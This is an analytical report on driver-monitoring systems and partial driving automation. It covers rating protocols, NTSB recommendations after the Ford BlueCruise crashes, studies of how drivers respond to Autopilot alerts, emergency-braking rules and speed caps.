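### Ratings that carmakers can ignore

Carmakers have to meet Euro NCAP's and IIHS's criteria to get good ratings from them, but neither organization has legal power. The table compares the time limits in Euro NCAP's protocol with those in European law and in Ford's 2022 system.

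| Rule | Legal force | Limit for one look away | Limit for repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's 2022 system | None; Ford chose it | 5 seconds | None |
| EU distraction warning | Compulsory for new cars | 3.5 or 6 seconds, depending on speed; low gazes only | None |
| UN Regulation 171 | Condition of approval for the Level 2 systems it covers | 5 seconds | Maker must have a strategy; no figure |
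| Euro NCAP | Voluntary rating | 3 to 4 seconds | 10 seconds in 30, or another method |

Driver monitoring is worth 25 points in Euro NCAP's safety rating from 2026, up from 2, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*. Fifteen of those points are for detecting distraction, divided equally between long looks away, repeated short looks and phone use. The rest are for detecting impairment, sleep and unresponsive drivers.

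To earn any of the points, a system must be on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to turn it off with a single quick press of a button. If the car offers partial automation, that system must also score at least half marks for driver monitoring in a separate Euro NCAP assessment.

The protocol has a gap that matters for the Ford crashes. It awards points for detecting a phone held in several positions around the steering wheel and in front of the windshield, but it excludes the central part of the driver's view. In the NTSB's test, the phone was at the top of the wheel, in line with the road, which seems close to the excluded area. A car could therefore earn full marks for phone detection and still make the same mistake as Ford's system.

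The protocol also lets a car stop issuing distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the car responds to distraction in some other way, such as by making its collision warnings more sensitive. This is probably a concession to drivers who find repeated alerts annoying, but it could have allowed a driver like the one in San Antonio to silence the warnings before the most dangerous part of his trip.

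Euro NCAP takes driver annoyance seriously. Its staff drive each car on public roads, and its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows it to withhold points for a feature that causes serious driver acceptance problems. A carmaker therefore can't earn a good rating just by making its alerts as frequent as possible.

IIHS published its procedure for rating partial automation in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects that the driver is holding a phone-sized object, and how well it resists attempts to fool the steering sensor. *Consumer Reports* has rated such systems since 2023. The NTSB notes that the two organisations have rated some of the same vehicles differently, so a buyer could draw opposite conclusions from the two ratings. A government standard would set a minimum, though some differences between ratings would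 remain.

### The gap in American rules

When the NTSB published its Ford report in March 2026, the United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB had been asking for one since 2020. After the Mountain View crash, it recommended that NHTSA and SAE International develop a standard together, and that NHTSA then require every new Level 2 car to meet it.

SAE never replied to the NTSB, and NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that the association had shown little interest. NHTSA added that it had enough expertise to write a standard itself. It was already researching driver monitoring, partly to meet a requirement in the 2021 infrastructure law, and it presented initial results at a public meeting in November 2025. In 2022 it had listed driver monitoring as an emerging technology in a ten-year plan for its safety ratings. The NTSB objected that such systems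 were "far from novel" and that other countries already rated them.

The NTSB closed its 2020 recommendations and replaced them with a more specific one. In a letter of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving that can minimise disengagement, complacency and misuse. At a minimum, these systems would have to:

- warn drivers about short glances away from the road that add up over a prolonged period;
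- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, such as a phone;
- issue alerts, using more than one of the senses, at intervals that keep the time spent looking away as short as possible.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the same three changes in its new vehicles. It requested replies from both within 90 days, or by mid-July 2026.

The first and third requirements look achievable, since Euro NCAP already scores cars against similar ones. But the recommendation includes no time limits, so NHTSA would have to choose them, and the San Antonio figures show that details matter a lot, such as how long a look must last to reset the count. The second requirement is harder to meet. Euro NCAP's rules, which the NTSB cites as evidence that the technology is mature, leave out the central area where a look at a phone is hardest to distinguish from a look at the road.

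Neither recommendation covers cars already on the road. New vehicles may need different cameras to recognise a phone in front of the windshield. But the 2022 Mach-E already measured every glance it would need to count, so Ford could perhaps make older cars track repeated glances with a software update, much as Tesla tightened Autopilot's checks in its 2023 recall.

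## Does driver monitoring prevent misuse and crashes?

Driver monitoring can prevent a crash only if the car detects that the driver isn't watching and its alerts bring her attention back to the road early enough for her to avoid a hazard the car has missed. The evidence that cars can detect inattention is fairly good, but the evidence that alerts restore attention is mixed. No published study appears to have measured whether monitoring reduces crashes.

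### Cameras compared with steering sensors

In *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), the American motoring association AAA tested four cars on a 24-mile loop of toll road in southern California. Two monitored the driver with a camera (a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester), and two relied on the steering wheel (a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3). For ten minutes at a time, the drivers took their hands off the wheel and pretended to be distracted, looking either down or towards the centre console.

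Cars with cameras alerted drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than cars with steering sensors, or 0.9 miles sooner at 65 mph. Their drivers were also engaged about five times as much of the time. When drivers tried to beat the systems, for example by nudging the wheel now and then, the cameras still allowed over 2 minutes of inattention and the steering sensors over 5 minutes.

This is good evidence that cameras detect distraction better, but how much better is less certain. AAA tested only two cars of each kind, and some of the 50 seconds may come from how long carmakers chose to wait before an alert. The drivers were also AAA staff acting out distraction, so the test doesn't show how distracted owners would respond.

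### A month of Autopilot alerts

The best evidence on how drivers respond in real use comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in a journal in 2025). Researchers from IIHS and MIT studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and gave each a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to drive for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers with the steering sensor, not the cabin camera.

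Its alerts began silently, with a grey icon, a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car chimed. If she still did nothing, the car eventually sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked her out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive. The car could skip stages.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every 3.2 miles, or one every three minutes at 65 mph. They ended 98% of the alerts at the silent first stage, after about 3 seconds on average. The table shows how this changed over the month, with the researchers' estimates for the rates and simple counts for the lockouts.

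| Week | Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

One reading is that the system works. Escalated alerts fell by 64%, so drivers became much less likely to let an alert continue. Long lapses are generally more dangerous than short ones, so responding sooner could make drivers safer. Mueller told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior".

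The other interpretation is that drivers learned to do the minimum needed to stop the alerts. First-stage alerts rose by 26%. Drivers ended about two-thirds of all alerts by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14% by turning a dial on the wheel. When they took both hands off again after an alert, they did so after an average of 1.6 seconds, and about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first. Over the month, the share of time around first-stage alerts that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points. IIHS president David Harkey said that if people are trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will just nudge the wheel.

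Both interpretations are partly right, because the car measured force on the steering wheel and drivers got better at applying it. The fall in long lapses is a real improvement, but the rest of the evidence better fits the less favorable interpretation.

The trial can't show how much of this the alerts caused, because no group drove without them. Drivers may simply have grown complacent, as two of the three groups in the Volvo trials seem to have done. The researchers also analysed behaviour only during alerts and in the 10 seconds before and after them, so they would have missed a driver who was distracted all month but nudged the wheel often enough to avoid every alert.

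### Do alerts bring the eyes back?

Autopilot's first-stage alerts initially drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers looked at the road, windows and mirrors 77% of the time in the 10 seconds before an alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Glances at the central screen rose from 12% to 32% during the alert, presumably because the message appeared there. Phone use, eating and other activities unrelated to driving fell only from 26% of the time before the alert to 23% afterwards.

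These alerts did little to improve visual attention. Drivers stopped whatever they were doing when alerted, even if they were watching the road, and then went back to it. The results for escalated alerts were no better, but only 30 of those had usable glance data. About a third of the first-stage alerts also lacked glance data, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

An alert that responds to the driver's gaze should do better, since nudging the wheel won't silence it. Both Ford drivers seem to have looked up after their alerts, but the San Antonio driver soon went back to the screen. Drivers could also satisfy Ford's timer with little effort, because a very short glance was enough. We need a month-long trial of a camera-based system to find out whether drivers learn to satisfy it with brief glances as readily as Tesla's drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

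NHTSA's *Driver Monitoring System (DMS) in SAE L2 Driver Support Systems* (2025) proposes a larger but much shorter study. It would track the eyes of 120 people from the Phoenix area during a single planned 55-minute drive in partly automated cars, and ask another 144 people about monitoring in focus groups. The drive could show how drivers first respond to different systems, but it is too short to show what they learn over weeks. The study would also measure behaviour rather than crashes.

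### Do lockouts deter anyone?

A lockout forces the driver to steer for the rest of the trip, but whether it changes her behaviour on later trips is less clear. In the Autopilot trial, the number of lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts are effective deterrents.

That conclusion rests on very few people. Only four of the 14 drivers were ever locked out, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver responded faster over time, which is encouraging, but was locked out a dozen times in a month.

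Some drivers may not have understood the penalty. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within 2 seconds of a lockout. Mueller and colleagues note that many owners misunderstand lockouts, including owners whose cars have them. A driver who thinks the system has malfunctioned won't learn much from being locked out.

The trial took place before Tesla's 2023 recall, which added one-week suspensions for repeated forced shut-offs, so its results can't show whether a longer penalty would deter people more.

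### The missing evidence on crashes

Researchers have studied whether partial automation as a whole prevents crashes, which is a different question from whether driver monitoring does. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 states to compare cars with and without partial automation. It examined the crashes that partial automation should be best at preventing, which are rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures on highways with entrance and exit ramps.

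BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs that had only lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts out of its lane. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on highways than those with only simpler safety systems, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or lower, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT. Other factors, such as better headlights or more careful drivers, probably explain at least some of the difference.

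Insurance claims support the same conclusion. IIHS reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and that adding ProPILOT brought no further benefit.

Both systems required hands on the wheel, so neither study provides evidence about cameras. The closest evidence is a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues, which Cicchino summarises. It compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, which monitors the driver with a camera, and found no meaningful difference in their risk of rear-end and lane-departure crashes on highways.

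Equal crash rates in cars with and without Super Cruise don't show that the driver-monitoring camera is useless, because the cars with Super Cruise have both the automation and the camera, and the others have neither. The rates would be equal if the automation made drivers less watchful and the camera made up for it, or if neither had any effect. To tell which is true, researchers would have to vary the monitoring and keep the automation the same.

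### A study that would settle it

A carmaker could run such a study with a software update. It could send a stricter alert rule, such as one that counts repeated short glances, to a randomly chosen half of its cars, and to the rest a year later. No car would have weaker monitoring than before. Researchers would compare crashes between the two halves.

The study would have to be large because crashes are rare. The table shows roughly how many cars the maker would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. The calculations use the invented rate from earlier, 0.3 crashes per million automated miles, and an assumed 6,000 automated miles per car per year.

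| True effect of the stricter rule | Crashes needed, both groups | Miles needed, both groups | Cars needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents half of crashes | About 75 | 330 million | 55,000 |
| Prevents a fifth of crashes | About 640 | 2.4 billion | 400,000 |

Tesla has enough cars to study whether driver monitoring prevents crashes, since its 2023 recall alone covered two million. The recall update reached cars gradually, which allowed a comparison of crashes per mile between cars that had it and cars that were still waiting, but nobody has published one.

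The researchers should also count crashes in manual driving. If stricter alerts annoy people into switching the automation off, any crashes they then have are part of the effect of the alerts. The study would then need more cars, because ordinary crashes would make the difference harder to detect.

A cheaper alternative would be to use existing records to compare similar models with different monitoring. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, already examines driver assistance in cars from model years 2015 to 2023. But cars with different monitoring usually also differ in their automation and their buyers, so the results would be harder to interpret than those of a randomised trial.

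### Objections to monitoring

False alarms are a common complaint, and Autopilot's steering sensor produced many. In 52% of the first-stage alerts for which Mueller and colleagues could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. These drivers nearly always responded within seconds, despite fears that false alarms will lead drivers to ignore alerts or stop using the system. More likely, the alerts did harm by teaching them to twist the wheel rather than check the road.

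Drivers who switch off partial automation in irritation may not lose much safety, because there is no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes. They would lose more if they also switched off emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. Cicchino cites studies in which collision warning and emergency braking cut the risk of rear-end crashes by up to 50%.

A harder objection is that drivers can look at the road without paying attention to it. In Victor and colleagues' track tests, 28% of drivers crashed while looking straight at the object they hit. This limits how many crashes monitoring can prevent, but monitoring is still useful because a driver looking at her lap almost certainly can't see a stopped truck.

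Engineers are trying to make driver monitoring more effective. NHTSA's *Assessment of Contextual Driver Monitoring Systems (DMS)* (2026) describes a planned simulator experiment with 48 people. Presumably, half would use an ordinary monitoring system and half a prototype that also tracks heart rate, the car's motion and whether the driver has looked at nearby hazards. Participants would read numbers aloud from a tablet while driving, and in the last of four drives they would have to avoid an obstacle that suddenly came into view.

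The prototype may well give better-timed alerts. But it can check whether a driver has looked at a hazard only if the car has detected it, and the worst crashes involve hazards the car has missed. It also might not help drivers like those in the track tests, who looked at the object and expected the car to deal with it.

Monitoring might encourage overreliance if drivers assume that no alert means they are paying enough attention. Super Cruise users, whose cars monitor them with cameras, were the most comfortable of the three groups in the 2022 IIHS survey with letting the car drive unwatched. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to say they could do other things better and more often with the system on. But Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off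 the wheel, which could easily explain their confidence.

The Autopilot trial gives this objection more support, since drivers seem to have learned how long they could safely ignore the car. Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts could start earlier and escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering them. This would make it harder for drivers to rely on the alerts to tell them when to pay attention, though the trial didn't test it.

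Cabin cameras also raise privacy concerns. An alert depends only on where the driver is looking at that moment, so the car could process the images and discard them at once. But stored images help investigators. In Philadelphia, the NTSB relied on a stored photograph to conclude that the driver was probably using a phone. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a few images only when the car crashes, and to send them to the maker only with the owner's consent or a legal order. There is little evidence on what drivers would accept, but NHTSA would ask participants in its simulator study how comfortable they are with being monitored.

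Finally, monitoring may shift blame to drivers. George and colleagues note that drivers remain legally responsible even though they have less active control. Monitoring could make this worse by giving the manufacturer a log of every ignored alert to use against the driver, even if the car never detected the truck it hit.

But the log can also be evidence against the manufacturer, as in San Antonio, where the gaze data showed the weakness of Ford's alert rule. The risk of unfair blame is a good reason to give drivers and investigators access to the data, but it doesn't justify leaving drivers without alerts, which benefit the people in the stopped car ahead whoever is later held responsible.

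### Tesla relaxes its rules on texting

In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company would look at its safety statistics and then "allow you to text and drive" within "a month or two", according to Electrek. On 4 December, an X user asked him whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) allowed texting while driving. He answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025).

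Safety experts told Fortune that this was illegal. Sylhet Mirror's *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, as saying that Tesla was going to "allow their drivers to break the law". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) objected that Tesla was relaxing the rule without accepting liability. This is a stronger version of the complaint about blame, because the driver is still responsible for watching the road even though Tesla's chief executive tells him he may sometimes look at his phone.

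Musk's condition about traffic presumably means that the car allows more inattention when the road around it seems quiet. This is also a reason for concern, because the car can assess traffic only from what it has detected, and the driver is supposed to catch what it misses. Relaxing alerts on quiet roads could make drivers least attentive where they are least likely to expect a hazard that the car has missed.

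The rule could still be safe if Tesla's software now misses very few hazards. Musk said the decision would depend on safety statistics, but critics dispute Tesla's published figures. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's claims "weak and misleading".

Tesla's marketing may also undermine its alerts. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old. The fine print, however, requires the driver to watch the road. She points out that the people who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it.

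Representative Krishnamoorthi raised 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers in September 2026, 17 of them from that year, according to 凤凰网's *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (2026), a Chinese account of his letter. This doesn't show that sleeping became more common after Musk's announcement, since the number of videos depends on who films and posts them. Tesla could provide much better evidence by publishing crashes per mile for the same cars on the same kinds of road before and after it relaxed the alerts.

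## Which changes to the car should accompany driver monitoring?

An alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it can't slow a car doing 72 mph in a work zone, sober up an impaired driver, or make the brakes respond to a stopped vehicle. After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB therefore also recommended that Ford's new cars keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and set tighter limits on speeding.

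The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, to write guidelines for every maker of Level 2 systems. The four versions of the department's policy on automated vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5. According to the NTSB's letter, the new guidelines would cover running safety systems together, complacency and misuse, designs that keep drivers engaged, and top speeds that reflect what the whole system can do. Carmakers could ignore the guidelines, but the NTSB points out that NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on in-car screens became an accepted reference in the industry.

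### Keeping the system on suitable roads

A carmaker can use a map and satellite positioning to prevent a system from switching on outside a list of approved roads, which engineers call geofencing. This keeps drivers from using the system where there are hazards the car was never designed to detect, such as the crossing trucks in Williston and Delray Beach. If Autopilot had worked only on highways with ramps, neither driver could have used it there. They might still have crashed, but they would have had to steer, which is hard to do for long without looking at the road.

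The evidence for geofencing comes from individual crashes like these, not from comparisons of crash rates. Geofencing would have made no difference in the San Antonio, Philadelphia and Mountain View crashes, because the cars were on the kind of highway where a geofence lets the system operate.

Ford restricts only its hands-free mode to Blue Zones, and the NTSB warned that drivers could use the hands-required mode in unsuitable conditions. Ford may have reasoned that a driver with her hands on the wheel is involved enough to handle ordinary roads. But drivers in the Autopilot trial learned to nudge the wheel and carry on with what they were doing, so requiring hands on the wheel is a weak safeguard.

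A fixed map also can't account for temporary changes. In Ford's system, a closed or narrowed lane usually ends hands-free driving, but a work zone with a lower speed limit does not. The NTSB listed this among Ford's design deficiencies, but it recommended only that Ford consider "traffic and highway complexity" when deciding how much speeding to allow, not that Ford ban hands-free driving in work zones.

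Geofencing requires the maker to do some map upkeep and prevents owners from using the feature on ordinary roads, which is less convenient for them but probably not much less safe.

### Emergency braking that stays on and works at speed

A Ford driver can switch off automatic emergency braking after starting the car, and it comes back on at the next start. Preventing BlueCruise from running while the braking is off looks like a simple software change. It would mainly disadvantage drivers who had switched the braking off because of false alarms. But the braking was on in both 2024 crashes and did nothing, so the harder task is to make it brake for stopped vehicles when the car is travelling at highway speed.

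An American rule already addresses this. In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires emergency braking on all new light vehicles and sets out how well it must perform, including at night on low beams:

- At up to 62 mph, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one.
- Between 62 and 90 mph, the car must brake, but the rule doesn't say by how much it must reduce the impact speed.
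- At up to 45 mph, the car must avoid hitting pedestrians.

In Philadelphia, a car that met this standard and kept to the 45 mph limit would have had to avoid the Elantra completely. The San Antonio car was going about 74 mph, so it would only have had to brake, and braking a moment before impact would have been enough to comply. In practice it would probably have braked earlier, because a car that can stop from 62 mph must be able to recognise an obstacle at least 146 feet away. The NTSB estimated that braking from that distance could have reduced the San Antonio car's impact speed to 39 mph.

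The automatic emergency braking rule was due to apply to most new vehicles from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The change is not yet final, despite the title of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment before NHTSA can finalize it. NHTSA says preliminary tests found that 2025 models have difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on unnecessary braking.

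*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the proposal an "unnecessary delay". The group finds it confounding that the department seeking the delay is also speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which themselves rely on automatic braking.

NHTSA's worry about false alarms is reasonable, but its test results also support restricting partial automation in the meantime. If 2025 models can't reliably avoid a vehicle at high speed in the dark, they offer little protection when a driver stops watching in those conditions. NHTSA's announcement doesn't mention partial automation.

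Nearly all new cars already have emergency braking, so the delay mainly affects how well it works. Safety ratings may push makers to improve it before the law requires them to. According to the NTSB, IIHS raised its top test speed from 25 to 43 mph in 2025, and Euro NCAP's protocol for adaptive cruise control includes approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph.

### Speeds the sensors can handle

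A car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so modest speeding adds a lot of energy to a crash. In Philadelphia the Ford was going 72 mph where the limit was 45, so it had (72 ÷ 45)², or 2.56, times the energy it would have had at the limit.

The table also gives the distance a car needs to stop, assuming, as the NTSB did, very hard braking (1 g) that takes 0.2 seconds to build up. The distances are rounded to the nearest 5 feet and exclude any time the car needs to recognise the hazard.

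| Speed | Why it matters | Energy compared with 45 mph | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | Limit in the Philadelphia work zone | 1 | 80 feet |
| 62 mph | Highest speed at which Standard 127 requires the car to avoid a vehicle | 1.90 | 145 feet |
| 65 mph | Most that Ford's speed assistance would have allowed in Philadelphia | 2.09 | 160 feet |
| 72 mph | Actual speed in Philadelphia | 2.56 | 195 feet |
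| 80 mph | Top speed of hands-free BlueCruise | 3.16 | 235 feet |
| 113 mph | Top speed of hands-required BlueCruise | 6.31 | 460 feet |

Suppose three cars start braking equally hard at the same point, from 45, 65 and 72 mph. The two faster cars are still going about 47 and 56 mph where the slowest one stops. So the Philadelphia crash would still have been very dangerous with Ford's speed assistance at its loosest setting, 20 mph over the limit. The driver would have had only about half a second more to see the Elantra.

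The NTSB concluded that the 20 mph allowance cancels the usual benefit of speed assistance. It asked Ford to use "appropriate speed tolerances" but didn't suggest a number. It also argued that drivers can't sensibly choose the tolerance, because they would have to know how poorly emergency braking works in the dark and with stationary objects.

The San Antonio car was barely speeding, so that crash is a reason to cap speed based on what the sensors can handle. The NTSB called BlueCruise's 113 mph maximum "clearly excessive", and it is well above 90 mph, where Standard 127's requirements end.

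A strict cap of this kind would be hard on carmakers. If a car could reliably avoid stopped vehicles at night only up to 50 mph, its hands-free mode would have to be limited to 50 mph after dark. Few people would want to drive that slowly on an interstate with a 70 mph limit, and doing so could be dangerous. The maker would effectively have to give up hands-free highway driving at night until the car's braking improved. Customers would lose a valuable feature, but that follows from restricting the system to what its sensors can handle.

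A cap tied to the posted limit has smaller drawbacks. Cameras can misread signs, maps go out of date, and a car that obeys a work-zone limit may be slower than the traffic behind it. A driver who resents the cap may also switch off the automation and speed manually, so the NTSB's 2023 request that all carmakers provide at least a speeding warning is a useful complement. The request followed a crash in North Las Vegas involving a manually driven car going over 100 mph.

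### Steering with the driver

Monitoring responds only after a driver has disengaged. *The Rules of Engagement* (Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, 2024) proposes designing the steering to keep the driver involved.

*Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, an earlier paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura from the steering supplier JTEKT, explains how the driver and the automation share the steering. Most cars add the force of the driver's hands to the force of the automation. Strong automation holds the lane well but resists the driver's steering, while weak automation gives way easily but lets the car wander. Many carmakers work around this trade-off with an override that switches off the automation's steering when the driver pushes hard enough.

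Their alternative, called admittance control, adds angles instead of forces. The software estimates how far the driver's push would turn the wheel and shifts its target angle by that amount. The car can then hold its lane precisely and still yield smoothly when the driver pushes the wheel.

Precise automated steering tempts drivers to let go of the wheel. For systems that require hands on the wheel, the three engineers therefore suggest that the car help steer only while the driver is applying force to it, much as power steering does. If the driver lets go, the car stops centring itself, and a simpler safety system intervenes only if the car starts to leave the lane.

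They tested this with six people on one kilometre of straight road at 50 km/h, measuring the power each driver put into the wheel. Drivers did more of the steering than with ordinary lane centring and less than when driving manually, a result the design nearly guarantees. Participants were also told to keep their hands on the wheel, so the test can't show whether drivers on a long highway trip would do so by choice, or where they would look.

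A larger study offers some support. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with Ford, Nissan, Tesla or General Motors systems. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when a driver steered within the lane, while the Tesla and General Motors systems cut out. The owners watched videos filmed from a car using their own brand's system, including one in which the car overtook a pickup and trailer that had been swerving. In response to that video, Ford and Nissan owners were 29% more likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane, and 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel.

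The second figure reflects a small absolute difference, since only about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners chose "no hands". On an empty road, the two groups' answers about hands-free driving did not differ meaningfully. The answers also describe intentions rather than observed behaviour, and the brands differ in more than their steering. Most owners of all four brands thought that their system stayed on when they steered, so if the design affects drivers, it does so without most of them knowing how it works.

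In a simulator study by George and colleagues, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and drivers reacted sooner with shared steering than with automated steering that switched off when they pushed the wheel. However, the researchers identified reactions differently in the two modes, and someone who merely held the wheel steady might have counted as reacting under shared steering. Drivers also kept a somewhat larger margin from the motorcycle with shared steering, which is better evidence of a benefit, though the difference was smaller.

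Shared steering would not have helped either Ford driver. BlueCruise already allowed small steering corrections, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that shared steering helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel. A maker would have to choose between shared steering and the hands-free driving it advertises. Many customers would prefer hands-free driving. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 66% to 76% of each brand's owners preferred to let the system steer, while no more than 18% wanted to be involved.

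### Detecting alcohol

Cars could detect drunk drivers with breath or touch sensors, or with cameras and software that look for signs of impairment. Since 2022 the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require such a system in all new vehicles. It would have to work without any action by the driver and be able to prevent or limit driving.

NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but missed its November 2024 deadline for a rule. In March 2026 the NTSB reported that NHTSA expected to finish analysing the comments by November 2026 and had set no date for a proposed or final rule. The NTSB has urged NHTSA to use existing sensors, for example by including them in its safety ratings, instead of waiting for a standard that may be unachievable.

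Alcohol detection might have prevented both Ford crashes, since the driver of the stopped Honda in San Antonio was also drunk. But the Honda was a 1999 model, and if a rule required detection only in new cars, decades would pass before cars that old had it.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor wrongly stops a sober driver once in every 10,000 starts. Someone who starts her car 1,000 times a year would be stranded only about once a decade, but with 100 million such cars, drivers would be stranded 10 million times a year.

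A milder response is to keep the automation off, but this is questionable because the drunk driver would then have to steer. The NTSB asked NHTSA to consider the opposite approach, in which a car that detects impairment uses lane keeping, cruise control and emergency braking to reduce the danger. If the trip had already started, the car could use these systems to slow down and stop.

### Names that match the car

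A misleading name is easy to change. NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot", and Canellas and Haga complain that drivers "are sold the fantasy of being a passenger" while remaining fully liable. The NTSB says only that marketing may contribute to misunderstandings.

The survey by Mueller and colleagues suggests that names have a limited effect. The researchers asked owners whether their system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer.

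| System | Designed for hands-free driving? | Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes, on certain roads | 47% |
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Yes, on certain roads | 34% |

More Nissan owners than General Motors owners believed this, although Nissan's system has "Assist" in its name and General Motors heavily advertises hands-free driving. All of these owners used their systems at least sometimes and had passed a short test on reading the display. The survey gives little reason to expect that a new name would change what owners do after a year of trouble-free driving. Accurate names are still worth having, because buyers shouldn't have to unlearn the advertising.

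### What each measure leaves undone

| Failure | Technical measure | Monitoring measure | What remains with the technical measure alone | What remains with monitoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver uses the system on unsuitable roads | Geofencing | Stricter attention checks near junctions | Inattention on approved highways | Crossing traffic that appears too late even for an attentive driver |
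| Car misses a stopped vehicle | Emergency braking that stays on and works at speed | Alerts for long and repeated glances away | Hazards the brakes still miss | Drivers who see the hazard and expect the car to stop |
| Car goes too fast | Caps based on the limit and the sensors | Earlier alerts at higher speeds | Inattention at a legal speed | Attentive drivers with too little time to stop |
| Driver gradually disengages | Shared steering | Camera that tracks the eyes | Eyes or mind elsewhere while the hands steer | Drivers who learn the minimum that avoids an alert |
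| Driver is drunk | Breath or touch sensor | Camera that looks for signs of impairment | Drugs and drowsiness | Drivers whom the car identifies only after they have set off |
| Driver expects too much of the car | Accurate names and clear displays | Alerts that explain what the car can't detect | Trust that builds up with experience | Misunderstandings that never trigger an alert |

The speed cap and the emergency braking interlock look like the best changes to make first, because both use equipment that the 2022 Ford already had. Better braking would probably prevent more harm than either, but it depends on technology that NHTSA says isn't ready.

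### Do partly automated cars crash less?

Some people think this whole list is unnecessary, and others think it doesn't go far enough. Both positions depend partly on whether partial automation already makes driving safer.

The best independent evidence, a study by Cicchino, found no convincing reduction in crashes from driving automation beyond what emergency braking and lane departure prevention achieve. The NTSB cites the study as part of growing evidence that driving automation offers convenience without necessarily improving safety.

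The study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, because IIHS couldn't tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed. If drivers used it for a fifth of their highway miles, halving the crash rate on those miles would lower the overall highway rate by only 10%, which is easy to miss. Doubling it would raise the overall rate by 20%. The insurance data dilute any effect further, because they don't record the type of road and include many low-speed collisions. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the results may not apply to the latest systems.

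Carmakers know when their systems are on, so their own figures could in principle be much better. The simplest comparison, crashes per mile with the system on and off, is misleading because people use automation on easier roads. In this invented example, the system has no effect at all:

| | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per million highway miles | Crashes per million city miles | Overall crashes per million miles |
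|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| System off | 40% | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |

The maker could truthfully advertise less than half as many crashes per mile. The comparison would favor the system even more if drivers switched it off in bad weather, as many Tesla owners do.

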